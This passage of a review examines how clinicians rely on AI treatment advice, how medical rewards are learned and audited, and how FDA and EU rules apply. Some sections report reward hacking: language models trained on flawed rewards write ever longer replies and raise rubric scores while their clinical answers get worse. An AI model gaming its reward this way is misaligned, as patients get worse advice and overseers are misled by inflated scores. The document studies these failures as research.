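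The same gap affects one of the few trials of reinforcement-learning advice on real patients. *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that recommends insulin doses for hospital patients. The system learned from the records of 12,981 patients, partly by imitating their clinicians' doses and partly by trying doses on a model of how patients respond. In a first study with 20 patients, endocrinologists reviewed 40 of its treatment plans twice, at least two weeks apart. They found about 70 per cent acceptable at the first review and adopted 77.5 per cent at the second.

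In the trial that followed, physicians adopted 90.2 per cent of the system's recommendations for 16 patients over five days. The patients' mean blood glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L, and none had a severe episode of low blood sugar. The trial had no control group, so nobody knows how much of the fall the physicians would have achieved alone.

Wang and colleagues interpret the rising adoption as growing trust. The doctors may have learned how good the advice was, or they may have begun to check it less. There is some evidence for the first explanation, because an expert panel had earlier preferred the system's plans to the treating physicians' plans in about 64 per cent of comparisons. But the trial included no deliberately bad advice, so the 90.2 per cent adoption rate is as consistent with the third doctor in the table as with the second.

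### Safe and unsafe advice in a simulated intensive-care unit

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, deliberately included bad advice in a simulation with 38 intensive-care physicians. The simulated ward had a patient mannequin, a working monitor, a paper chart and a nurse played by an experimenter. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis and, for each one, prescribed fluid and a vasopressor for the next hour. They then saw a recommendation on a screen and could change the doses. Finally, they said whether they would stop the recommendation if a machine were about to carry it out.

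The researchers wrote all six recommendations themselves. Four were safe, and two involved extreme over- or underdosing. The physicians believed the advice came from an AI system that had done well on old records but had not yet been tested prospectively.

The physicians stopped 83 per cent of the unsafe recommendations. The paper's abstract gives 92 per cent, but that figure also counts physicians who asked for a senior colleague's opinion, on the assumption that the colleague would have rejected the advice. The physicians also stopped 29 per cent of the safe recommendations, so they under-relied as well as over-relied.

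Under-reliance becomes the larger problem when bad advice is rare. If 10 of 1,000 recommendations were unsafe, physicians with these stopping rates would stop about 8 of the unsafe ones and 287 of the safe ones. The rates would probably change, though, because a third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe, and doctors who see a bad recommendation once a month may check less carefully.

The experiment may also overstate how many errors physicians catch, as Festor and colleagues acknowledge, because the unsafe doses were extreme. A reward with one slightly wrong weight would make doses a little too high or too low. Those errors are harder to spot, since the physicians' own first prescriptions varied widely even though they all had the same information.

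Colleagues also influenced physicians' decisions. Physicians with less than five years of intensive-care experience asked for a second opinion in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 28 per cent for more experienced physicians. In one unsafe case per physician, the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the physician's mind. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, were persuaded to accept advice they had been about to reject.

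### Negotiating with the AI Clinician

Doctors can also take part of a recommendation and leave the rest. In *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, Sivaraman and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician on 18,143 patients from MIMIC-IV and showed its advice to 24 intensive-care clinicians. Each clinician thought aloud while deciding how to treat four patients from the database, the first without advice and the other three with it. The researchers chose moments at which the AI's advice differed from what clinicians had usually done.

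The advice changed few decisions. Clinicians chose the same direction of treatment as the AI for both fluids and vasopressors in about 42 per cent of cases when they saw its advice, and in 33 per cent when they did not. Each condition had 24 decisions, so the difference was two decisions.

The recordings are more informative than the averages because they show how each clinician used the advice. Seven clinicians ignored it throughout. Twelve followed it selectively, for example by accepting the vasopressor but not the dose, or by giving fluid first and keeping the vasopressor in reserve. Three either followed each recommendation completely or dismissed it, and two let the advice influence every decision.

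Published estimates of a policy's value apply only if clinicians follow the policy at every step, so negotiation undermines them. Clinicians using the AI departed 36 times from the treatment that most of the senior physicians had chosen unaided, and only 6 of those decisions fully matched the AI's advice. The other 30 would have given patients a treatment that neither the senior physicians nor the AI had proposed, and whose value no off-policy evaluation had estimated.

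A learned reward has an advantage over a policy alone because it can also score a clinician's alternative plan, such as giving the fluid but withholding the vasopressor, if someone can predict how the patient will respond.

The study cannot show whether 42 per cent is too much agreement or too little, because these cases have no accepted right answer. Some of the resistance was probably sensible. Eleven clinicians first wanted to gather bedside information that the AI did not have, for instance by using ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help.

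### Lower trust does not always lead to refusal

In the study by Choudhury and colleagues, 59 registered nurses and 9 physicians reviewed 21 short fictional cases, each with an AI-generated diagnosis and recommendation. Ten recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. The participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16.5 per cent of the correct ones.

They trusted the wrong recommendations about 0.8 points less than the correct ones on a seven-point scale, yet they still accepted half of the wrong ones. A hospital that relied on a trust questionnaire would therefore have missed much of the danger.

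Overall, the participants made the right choice in 66 per cent of cases. The AI was wrong in 52 per cent, so someone who rejected all its advice would have been right that often. The participants' accuracy was this low even though they learned after each case whether the advice had been correct, and won or lost points accordingly.

These figures probably don't apply to intensive-care doctors. The participants came from an online survey panel, nobody checked their licences, and most were nurses, who do not usually make diagnoses. But the contrast with the simulated ward is useful, because a flawed reward is more likely to produce plausible errors than extreme ones. Specialists on the ward let through 17 per cent of extreme doses in their own field, whereas this group let through 50 per cent of wrong answers, which were often plausible.

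### How clinicians come to trust a system

Interviews with users of working systems suggest that trust depends less on understanding the model than developers tend to assume. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with 20 physicians and nurses at a community hospital that used TREWS, a machine-learning system that warns of sepsis. None of them fully understood how it worked, and some wrongly thought it checked readings against fixed thresholds. They did not expect that understanding its reasoning about a particular patient would change their decisions.

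The clinicians had come to trust TREWS by watching how it behaved with different patients, hearing colleagues or department heads recommend it, and learning how researchers had validated it. They had little time to look at features such as the list of measurements behind an alert. One physician wanted to know the motives behind the tool, because using it meant "applying the judgment of the creators of that tool". A reward also contains its creators' judgment.

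Clinicians can learn from experience whether to trust a warning system more easily than whether to trust treatment advice. TREWS raised an alert only after a sign of organ dysfunction, so a clinician could go to the patient and check. A doctor cannot check a recommended vasopressor dose this way, because they never see what would have happened with a different dose. Doctors can therefore become comfortable with the advice over months of use without learning whether it is right.

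In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Schwartz, George and colleagues (2022) interviewed 17 clinicians who used a system that predicts when hospital patients will get worse. The clinicians wanted to understand its predictions. They also judged its accuracy by whether it agreed with them, trusting it more when it did and less when it didn't. Disagreement mattered less to those who treated the prediction as one piece of information among many.

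This is a particular hazard for rewards learned from clinicians' decisions. A system that optimises such a reward will usually agree with the clinicians, even where they share a mistake, so it can gain their trust without giving good advice. A system that corrected those mistakes would lose trust each time.

### Whether explanations help clinicians refuse bad advice

Explaining an AI model's recommendations may not help clinicians spot the bad ones, though developers often hope it will. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a 2023 JAMA study in which 457 US clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from written cases. Predictions from a deliberately biased AI model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw image-based explanations, their accuracy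 fell by 9.1 points instead, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The simulated ward gave a similar result. Beside each recommendation, the screen showed four explanations:

- how much better the AI rated its choice than the alternatives
- the predicted change in the patient's risk of death
- the five most influential measurements
- the three training examples that had influenced the advice most

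*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed the gaze of the 19 physicians whose eye-tracking data were usable. The physicians fixated on the AI screen an average of 962 times when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. Almost all of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations in unsafe cases and 75 in safe ones, a difference too small to establish with so few physicians.

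Asking users whether explanations help is a poor substitute for such measurements. The physicians rated the explanations 3.2 out of 4 for usefulness, but their ratings were unrelated to how much they looked at the explanations. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, a chart of influential measurements added about one point out of seven to clinicians' ratings of whether the AI had improved their confidence, but did not change their agreement with the AI.

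Results from medical imaging are also modest. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5 per cent, but this further gain was not significant.

There is some evidence that explanations can instead prompt people to think again. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension* studied people without medical training who read radiology reports. In some tasks, both their first answer and the AI's prediction were wrong, and seeing the explanation moved them towards the right answer, though clinicians may respond differently.

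### Explaining a recommendation and auditing a reward

None of these experiments tested an audit, which covers the whole reward before anyone uses it. An explanation, by contrast, accompanies one piece of advice about one patient, and the clinician reading it has to act soon.

The explanations in these studies did not show a reward. In the retrained AI Clinician, the chart of influential measurements showed why the program had placed a patient in one of its 750 groups, but not why it preferred a particular treatment for that group. Clinicians still tried to read the chart as a reason for the treatment. One could not see why low urea nitrogen should favour fluids over vasopressors, and rejected the advice. Another had expected the recommendation to depend on a different measurement, and spent effort guessing where it came from.

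An audit can also find errors that no single recommendation reveals. The weights in Chang and colleagues' linear reward favoured high lactate and coma, but a doctor who saw its advice one patient at a time would mostly have seen ordinary treatment.

No published experiment appears to have tested whether clinicians who review a reward before it is used catch a bad one, or whether patients are safer as a result. The closest example is from 2020, when a single intensivist reviewed the tree reward, but he was not given a flawed one. Without a direct test, the disappointing results for explanations are a reason not to assume that audits work, though they do not show that audits fail. A direct test would give some review groups a reward with a planted flaw, give others only the recommendations it produces for a sample of patients, and compare how many groups of each kind found the flaw.

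### Minutes at the bedside or weeks in a committee

A clinician at the bedside has too little time to audit a reward. Physicians in the simulated ward took an average of 5.4 minutes per patient, including the examination, both prescriptions and the AI's advice. At one minute per curve, a doctor would need about half an hour to read an additive reward with 29 measurements, and in a system with half-hour steps, the next decision would be due by then.

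A committee with several weeks has time for a full audit, and its members can include a statistician as well as clinicians. Festor and colleagues suggest that hospitals consider setting up AI ethics committees for continuing guidance and oversight, and such a committee could commission the audit.

A committee cannot see the patient. It may approve a reward that is right for most people in shock, while the doctor at the bedside knows that this patient's heart is failing or that an ultrasound has just shown too much fluid. The committee should decide whether the reward is fit for use and leave the bedside clinician to decide whether it suits the patient. The clinician's task is closer to what the physicians in the simulated ward did fairly well, recognising a dose that was clearly wrong for the patient.

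Dividing the work in this way creates a new risk that the committee's approval will make clinicians less watchful, since Henry's interviews suggest that clinicians are more willing to use a system when respected colleagues endorse it. The committee can counter this by publishing, with its approval, a list of what it did not check, such as blood pressure ranges with few recorded patients. It can also require that junior doctors use the system only when a senior colleague is available, as the results on second opinions suggest.

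The committee's members also need protection from automation bias. If they receive a single polished reward and a report of its accuracy, they may approve it without checking it closely, just as a tired doctor may accept a recommended dose. Planting flaws in some of the rewards they review would show whether they are reading closely.

### The US test for decision-support software

US law places the review with the professional who receives the recommendation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. Faruq and Deoras (2026), in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, list the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

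1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns or signals from devices such as monitors.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's test results or clinical guidelines.
3. Its purpose is to support a health-care professional with recommendations about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software when they decide about an individual patient.

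The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sets out its current interpretation in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). It published this guidance on 6 January 2026 to replace the September 2022 version, and reissued it with a small correction on 29 January. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the fourth criterion in ways other than those it recommends.

For that criterion, FDA recommends that developers state who should use the software, for which patients, and what data it needs. They should describe in plain language how they built and tested it, with enough detail about the data for clinicians to judge whether it represents their patients. For each recommendation, the clinician should see the relevant facts about the patient, including missing or unexpected values, and how the software's logic applies to them.

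FDA considers software for urgent decisions unable to meet the fourth criterion because the professional is unlikely to have time for an independent review. It adds that automation bias increases when people have to act quickly. The 2022 version of the guidance dealt with urgency under the third criterion. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington concludes that moving urgency to the fourth criterion leaves the overall approach unchanged, and notes that FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical.

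In its examples, FDA treats software as a device if it raises an alarm for sepsis or recommends an antidote for patients at high risk of poisoning by the heart drug digoxin. Software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood tests and suggests several options for intravenous fluids can be exempt if the clinician can also review the basis for those options.

### Whether a readable reward would pass

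A vasopressor adviser would almost certainly be a device, even if its reward were easy to read. Treating shock is urgent, so the adviser fails the fourth criterion. It probably fails the first as well, because FDA counts hourly readings of heart rate and blood oxygen as a pattern, and the adviser would use blood pressure readings at similar or shorter intervals. If it recommends a single dose, it may also fail the third, since FDA distinguishes a list of options from a specific directive. Failing the test brings the software under FDA oversight but does not ban it.

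Readable rewards are more likely to meet the criteria when decisions are slower, such as adjusting long-term diabetes medicines between clinic visits. The reward could produce a scored, ranked list of options, which suits the third criterion better than a single instruction. But the formula alone would not satisfy the fourth. FDA describes a program, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 sites, that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. It fails that criterion because clinicians cannot tell which information it uses, which variables drove a recommendation, or whether the developers tested it on separate data.

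A reward explains only part of a recommendation, which also depends on a prediction of how the patient will respond. In the vasopressor example, with a penalty of 0.3, the system recommends treatment if its model predicts a 0.8 chance of normal pressure with the drug. If the true chance is only 0.5, waiting is better, but a clinician cannot find this error by reading the reward. To review the recommendation, the clinician also needs the predicted response and the evidence for it.

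A committee's audit cannot replace this review either, because the fourth criterion concerns the professional who makes the decision. The audit could still supply much of the material for the review, including the plain-language description, the account of the data and the known weak points. The criterion also requires only that the software be intended to enable a review, which is easier to meet than showing that reviewers catch errors. FDA says that some developers may need to test usability, but the experiments with explanations suggest that clinicians can have the information and make little use of it.

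The exemption matters only for software that advises on patients. A hospital that learns a reward model to study its own doctors' priorities, and makes no recommendations about patients, is not providing decision support.

### Transparency and oversight in the European Union

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 sets duties for high-risk systems instead of exempting software that clinicians can review. AI in a medical device is generally high-risk if an outside body must assess the device, which is usual for software that guides treatment.

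Article 13 of the Act requires such a system to be transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to come with instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 14 requires oversight by people who are able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. The Act as adopted applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as August 2028.

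A readable reward would help with both articles, because it shows users what the system optimizes for and makes it easier to see when that objective does not fit a patient. It would not be enough for either, because users would still need to know how accurate the predicted responses are, and doctors who can read every weight cannot really oversee the system unless the hospital gives them the time and authority to refuse its recommendations.

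## Other sources for a medical reward: preferences, notes and language models

A doctor or committee can refuse a bad recommendation, but the system will still be optimizing for the goal its developers gave it. IRL infers that goal from treatment records, which a critic could call the wrong source. The records show what doctors did with the time, equipment and knowledge they had, but not whether the doctors were satisfied with the result, and they reflect patients' wishes only where doctors acted on them. Researchers have tried other sources, including discharge summaries, a language model's medical knowledge, patients themselves, and criteria that physicians write down.

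### What a comparison adds to a decision

Preference-based reward learning fits a reward to people's judgements about which of two courses of treatment went better, so that the course judged better gets a higher total. The method does not require doctors to have chosen good treatments, because people can rank two poor courses as easily as two good ones.

Comparisons of patients' courses can also distinguish between rewards that lead to the same decisions, such as the original and shaped rewards in the earlier example of a patient with low or normal pressure. Under the original reward, a patient with normal pressure throughout earns 10 points, and one who starts with low pressure and gets the drug at once earns 8.5. Under the shaped reward, the first earns only 5 and the second still earns 8.5. Any doctor would say that the patient whose pressure was never low had the better course, so this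 one comparison rules out the shaped reward.

The drawback is the cost of having clinicians read and compare thousands of stays.

### Reading the goal from discharge summaries

*Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* gets its comparisons from text that doctors have already written. Its method, CN-PR, uses the discharge summaries of 25,370 intensive-care stays for sepsis in MIMIC-IV:

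1. A language model, GPT-OSS-120B, reads each summary and scores the stay from 1 to 5. A death scores 1 if it was abrupt and perhaps avoidable, and 2 if it followed a long or irreversible decline. Survivors score 3 if they are left with severe complications, 4 after a partial recovery and 5 after a good one. The model also rates how much the summary reveals about sepsis treatment, and justifies its score in at most 40 words.
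2. A program pairs stays with different scores and treats the higher-scoring stay as the preferred one.
3. A neural network gives a reward to each four-hour step, based on 48 measurements and the doses of fluid and vasopressor. Training adjusts the network until preferred stays tend to have higher totals.
4. An offline algorithm learns a treatment policy from the finished reward.

The third step builds on a standard model of preferences:

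P(stay i preferred to stay j) = exp(Rᵢ) ÷ (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ))

Rᵢ is the total reward of stay *i*. A stay whose total reward is one point higher than another's has a 73 per cent chance of being preferred. CN-PR also requires a larger gap in reward when the two stays' scores are further apart, and gives such pairs more weight. If the summaries are equally informative, a pair scored 5 and 2 counts three times as much as a pair scored 5 and 4.

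Three clinicians checked the scoring on 150 summaries. They agreed with the model at 0.91 and with one another at 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The model therefore applies the scoring scale much as clinicians do, but the scale contains value judgements. It ranks a prolonged death above a sudden one, and the instructions steer the model towards a score of 3 for patients who leave for hospice care, even if that was what they wanted.

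A clinician can read the scale, the instructions and every justification, but can't read the reward in the same way because it is a neural network. The CN-PR paper makes it partly visible by plotting the average reward for each combination of doses. For mildly ill patients, the reward fell as doses rose. For the sickest patients, moderate treatment received a higher average reward than minimal treatment.

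That pattern makes clinical sense, but it could also come from hidden confounding, since patients who get high doses when their measurements indicate mild illness are probably sicker than they appear. One stay can also score higher than another simply because the patient arrived in better health.

### How well the sepsis reward did

The total CN-PR reward for a stay correlated more strongly with days free of organ support than a survival-only reward did (0.48 against 0.38), and more strongly with a score for where the patient went after discharge (0.59 against 0.41). The second correlation is partly circular, because the language model's input included the discharge destination when it scored the stay. The CN-PR reward correlated less strongly with death (−0.57 against −0.64). When the developers shuffled the scores among stays and trained again, the correlations almost disappeared, so the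 reward depends on what the summaries contain.

The developers judged the policy by measuring how far doctors' doses differed from its doses and relating this difference to patients' outcomes. Each additional standard deviation of disagreement was associated with 0.84 fewer days alive and free of organ support in the first week. Disagreement with this policy was linked to mortality about as strongly as disagreement with policies trained on survival.

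The result for organ support is weaker than it looks, because vasopressors count as organ support. A policy that recommends them sparingly will disagree most with doctors who gave a lot of them, and patients on vasopressors have fewer support-free days by definition. The analysis adjusted for how ill patients were at the start but not for how their illness developed, so it doesn't show whether agreeing with the policy helps patients or whether doctors agree with it more when patients need little treatment. The developers describe their findings as associations.

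They also trained a version of the reward on measurements that an Amsterdam hospital also records, and applied it unchanged to 4,404 patients there. The correlations with outcomes followed the same pattern. Nobody appears to have run even this test on rewards learned from doctors' decisions.

### Letting a language model write the formula

Xu, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *MEDR*, use a language model to write the reward itself. Their method, medR, first gives the model statistics on each measurement, such as how often it is missing and how it correlates with death and with treatment. The model picks the most important measurements and explains each choice. The program keeps those that win a majority over repeated runs, and clinicians check them. The model then writes a short Python program for a reward of this form:

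R = γΦ(s′, t + 1) − Φ(s, t) − λC(a)

Φ(s, t) = δ(t) × Σ_f ω_f S_f(v_f) U_f(Δt_f)

Φ is a "health potential". For each measurement *f*, S_f scores how healthy the value v_f is, U_f lowers that score as the reading gets older, and ω_f is a weight. The factor δ(t) shrinks the potential as the stay goes on. C(a) is a penalty that rises with the dose, weighted by λ. The language model writes several candidate programs, and Xu and colleagues choose the one that best balances three criteria: whether the total reward tracks survival and stable organ function, whether it favours up-to-date readings, and whether it favours improvement at low doses.

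The code is easy to audit. The sample sepsis reward that Xu and colleagues publish sets targets of 75 mmHg for mean pressure, 85 for heart rate and 1.6 or less for lactate. A reader can find two flaws in it with simple arithmetic. Its curve for mean pressure is symmetrical, so 55 and 95 mmHg both score 0.54 out of 1, although only 55 is an emergency. It also scales urine output over the full range in the raw data, from −3,000 to 4,400, so the difference between a healthy output and none is tiny, and a patient who produces no urine still scores about 0.94.

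A more serious problem is harder to see in the code. The two Φ terms are potential-based shaping, which normally accompanies another reward such as survival, but medR's only other term is a penalty for drug use. If the learning algorithm uses the same discount factor, the Φ terms cancel over a stay and leave only the potential of the last state minus that of the first. They then give no more reward for recovery at hour 10 than at hour 60, provided both patients end in the same condition. Xu and colleagues say that the time factor forces the policy to stabilise patients early, but the cancellation removes that incentive.

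The reward also gives little weight to the patient's last state. The sample's time factor halves every 48 hours and the discount is 0.99 per hour, so a patient's condition at hour 72 counts about 17 per cent as much as the same condition at hour 0. If the potential after the final step were set to zero, as shaping theory usually requires, the best policy would be to never give any drug. Reviewers would have to optimise the reward to notice this, because each line of the code looks reasonable.

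Xu and colleagues tested medR on records of sepsis (7,501 patients), mechanical ventilation (2,168) and dialysis (857). They scored all policies by off-policy evaluation, using a reward written by another language model, DeepSeek-R1. For sepsis, the doctors scored −54.5 and medR's best policy −12.4, but a policy trained on a simple organ-failure reward scored −13.1. For dialysis, medR scored −34.7 and a survival-only reward −35.0, with margins of more than 15 points either way. Simpler rewards therefore achieve nearly all of the apparent gain over doctors. The gain also depends on whether DeepSeek-R1's formula describes good care, which nobody has tested on patients.

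### Patients' goals

None of these sources involves asking patients what they prefer. *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)* cites an experiment that compared six attributes of cholesterol-lowering drugs. After the risk of liver damage, patients cared most about how they had to take the drug and how often. Health-care providers ranked those two attributes last. A reward learned from prescriptions would therefore give convenience almost no weight, although a patient who finds a drug inconvenient may stop taking it.

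PiPrO's answer is an adjustable weight, α, between the two groups:

score = α × community score + (1 − α) × physician score

A language model turns each of 10,000 invented cases into two lists of numbers, one for the community's view and one for the physicians'. A small network computes a score from each list, and a blend of the two scores gives the probability of an outcome, such as the patient taking a medicine as prescribed. Simulated community members give feedback on every case but sometimes make random errors. Simulated physicians give feedback on only a few cases and lean towards predicting that patients will take the medicine. The program adjusts α to increase agreement with both groups.

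As intended, α moved towards the physicians when community feedback became noisier, and towards the community when the physicians became more biased. But when only one group's feedback was unreliable, α tended to end near 0 or 1. Fixed values between about 0.4 and 0.6 predicted the outcome best in that case. The study involved no real patients or clinicians, and the method predicts an outcome instead of choosing a treatment.

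The simulation also assumes that each case has one right answer, so it treats disagreement as error. But patients who care more about convenience than doctors do are not wrong, and the noise in their answers can't determine how much their preferences should count. The most useful feature of PiPrO may be that α is visible, so a hospital committee could set it deliberately and record why. Other methods that PiPrO describes, such as LUQ-Learning, estimate each patient's priorities from survey answers and use them to choose treatments.

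*Eliciting patient preferences and predicting behaviour using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Snoswell, Snoswell and Ye, 2024) applies IRL to patients instead of doctors. It uses 1,026 records of patients' dealings with an immunology clinic in Brisbane. At each step, a patient has an in-person or video appointment and either attends or misses it. Maximum-entropy IRL gives each situation a weight between −1 and 1. For all patients together, the weight was −0.71 for video and −0.76 for in-person appointments, which suggests a slight preference for video. The 30 patients who needed an interpreter preferred in-person appointments (−0.77 against −1.00 for video), and the 30 First Nations patients preferred video (−0.63 against −0.86 for in-person).

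The weights are easy to read but not very reliable. The largest difference came from only eight privately funded patients. Experts estimated the transition probabilities instead of calculating them from the data. Several weights are exactly −1, the lowest value allowed, so their reported margins of zero result from that limit and don't show that the estimates are certain. The paper concludes that telehealth can reduce missed appointments, but its model predicts slightly more of them for video (odds ratio 1.02).

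Attendance is also hard to interpret, because the clinic chose the type of appointment and the patient only chose whether to attend. Someone may miss a video call because of a work shift or a poor connection. IRL will infer that they dislike video, the same kind of mistake it made with the shortage of infusion pumps. Asking patients directly avoids the problem, and Snoswell and colleagues report that a separate survey also found a general preference for video.

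Many patients in intensive care can't make choices or answer a survey. Their preferences, such as how much disability they would accept for a better chance of survival, would have to come from their earlier statements and their families. They can't be inferred from doctors' choices, because the chart looks the same whether a doctor respected a patient's wish to stop treatment or gave up too soon.

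### When the system is a language model

If the system is a language model that answers medical questions, the state is the conversation so far and the action is the reply. Developers can generate thousands of replies and have clinicians or another model grade them without treating anyone. They can compare two replies without predicting how a patient's body would respond, which removes one of the main difficulties of learning from charts. But they still don't know whether a patient who follows the advice will get better.

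Rewards for language models can also be learned from demonstrations, in the form of expert answers. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) train a neural network to distinguish good reasoning from bad. The good examples are experts' solutions and any of the language model's own solutions that reach the same answer. The bad examples are the model's solutions that reach a different answer and expert solutions with planted errors. The network's output is the reward used to train the language model.

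The study included a test on medical questions, with solutions written by language models and checked by doctors. Compared with plain imitation of those solutions, the best version of the reward raised accuracy from 65.4 to 67.1 per cent for one model and from 67.4 to 69.2 for another, but lowered it from 79.5 to 77.6 for a third. All three differences are within the margins of error. Using the reward to pick the best of 16 answers improved results by 0.1 to 5.8 points.

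An auditor would care more about whether the reward shows where reasoning goes wrong. Fanconi and colleagues introduced an error into one step of correct arithmetic solutions and looked for the sharpest drop in reward. In the best case, this drop was within seven tokens (word fragments) of the error 86 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent by chance. They did not measure this on medical questions, and a clinician cannot read the reward itself.

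### A readable reward with a loophole

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) restrict the reward to eight named properties of a reply: its helpfulness and harmlessness as scored by another model, its length, and its mix of topics. They learn one reward for replies to adults and another for replies to children. Each reward is a weighted sum of the eight properties, their squares and their pairwise products, so it has 44 weights. The weights can be inspected, but 44 is a lot to read, given that people struggled with an eight-feature formula in the apartment-price experiment.

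Reading the weights showed that length had a large positive weight for both audiences, so a model could increase its reward by writing more. When Wiliński and colleagues trained a model on this reward without updating it, the average reply grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, the reward usually scored the model's replies above the experts'.

Refitting the reward during training, by repeatedly comparing the demonstrations with the model's latest replies, kept the average reply near 648 tokens. It also improved quality. With refitting, the model beat its original version in 86 per cent of decided independent comparisons, against 58 per cent without. But refitting complicates an audit, because the reward changes after reviewers approve it. A fixed reward that left out length worked almost as well, at 84 per cent, and is easier to audit.

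The method has not been tested on medical tasks, and the "expert" replies came from GPT-5.1. A medical version could learn separate rewards for explaining a diagnosis to a patient and to a colleague.

### Physicians' criteria as rewards

Developers of medical language models now often use rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer must contain or avoid. A judge, usually another language model, checks the answer against each criterion. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a typical design, in which each criterion has a point value and the judge's verdicts are combined into a single reward.

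Physicians wrote criteria for individual conversations in the HealthBench benchmark, but doing this for every training case is expensive. In *Health-SCORE*, Yang, Janghorbani and colleagues (2026) condensed one part of HealthBench into 29 reusable criteria, such as staying faithful to the reported laboratory results. Two experts checked 500 of the decisions about which original criteria belong together and agreed on 95 per cent. For each question, a model selects the criteria that apply. Yang and colleagues report that models trained on the selected criteria do about as well as models trained on the physicians' case-by-case criteria.

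Other projects rely less on physicians. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) uses language models to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. *ConRub-Med* (2026) keeps only criteria that three different models support. Two medical experts, who did not know the source of each list, rated these criteria more clinically relevant than a list from one model.

A clinician can read a rubric more easily than any other reward described here, but reading the criteria is not enough. The usual reward adds up the points:

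reward = Σᵢ wᵢsᵢ ÷ (sum of the positive weights)

Here sᵢ is 1 if the reply meets criterion *i* and 0 if not, and wᵢ is the criterion's point value. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), training a small model on such a reward raised its score on HealthBench's case-specific criteria from 26.6 to 32.1. But its score on a separate set of physician-written criteria, which ask whether the reply gets the main decision right, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case.

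This happens because easy points can make up for the lack of an essential one. Before any training, naming a clinical item without analysing it raised a reply's reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. The OVISS reward had the same weakness, since enough hours of survival could offset a death.

A partial remedy is to group the criteria and give credit for a group only if the reply meets every criterion in it and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the score on the physicians' separate criteria to 36.8, still well below the untrained model's 54.1. The judge in these tests was a language model, and *MetaRubric* (2026) found that such judges sometimes give high scores for information the reply does not contain. Auditors of a rubric therefore have to check the judge and the rule for combining points as well as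 the criteria.

### Which sources can replace treatment records

| Source | Main assumption | Main cost | What a clinician can inspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment decisions (IRL) | Doctors chose nearly optimally | Modelling how patients respond | The formula, if its form is simple |
| Discharge summaries (CN-PR) | Better-scored stays had better care | Running a language model; clinicians' spot checks | The scale and each score, but not the reward |
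| A language model's code (medR) | The model knows what good care looks like | Generating and testing candidates | Every line of the reward |
| Patients' answers or behaviour | Answers or attendance reflect what patients want | Surveys, or records of patients' choices | The weights for each group |
| Physicians' rubrics | The criteria cover what matters, and the judge applies them correctly | Physicians' time | Every criterion and point value |

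Rubrics and medR can replace treatment records when the aim is to specify how a system should behave. They need no demonstrations, and reviewers can read them in full. They cannot replace those records when a hospital wants to learn what its own doctors are trying to achieve. Like any prescriptive reward, they also need evidence from patients' outcomes when used for treatment decisions.

Discharge summaries and patients' answers work better as complements to doctors' decisions than as replacements for them. A team could learn a range of rewards that fit the decisions, then discard those that contradict comparisons between hospital stays based on the summaries. Patients' answers could set the weights on outcomes that doctors and patients value differently, such as survival and independence at home.

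Conflicts between sources are also useful to an audit. Suppose the doctors' decisions imply that kidney damage hardly matters, while their discharge summaries describe new dialysis as a very bad outcome. Either the doctors are overlooking a consequence of their choices or the learned reward is wrong, and reviewers know which cases to examine. Reviewers should be more cautious when CN-PR, medR and model-written rubrics agree, because all three depend on language models trained on much of the same medical text.
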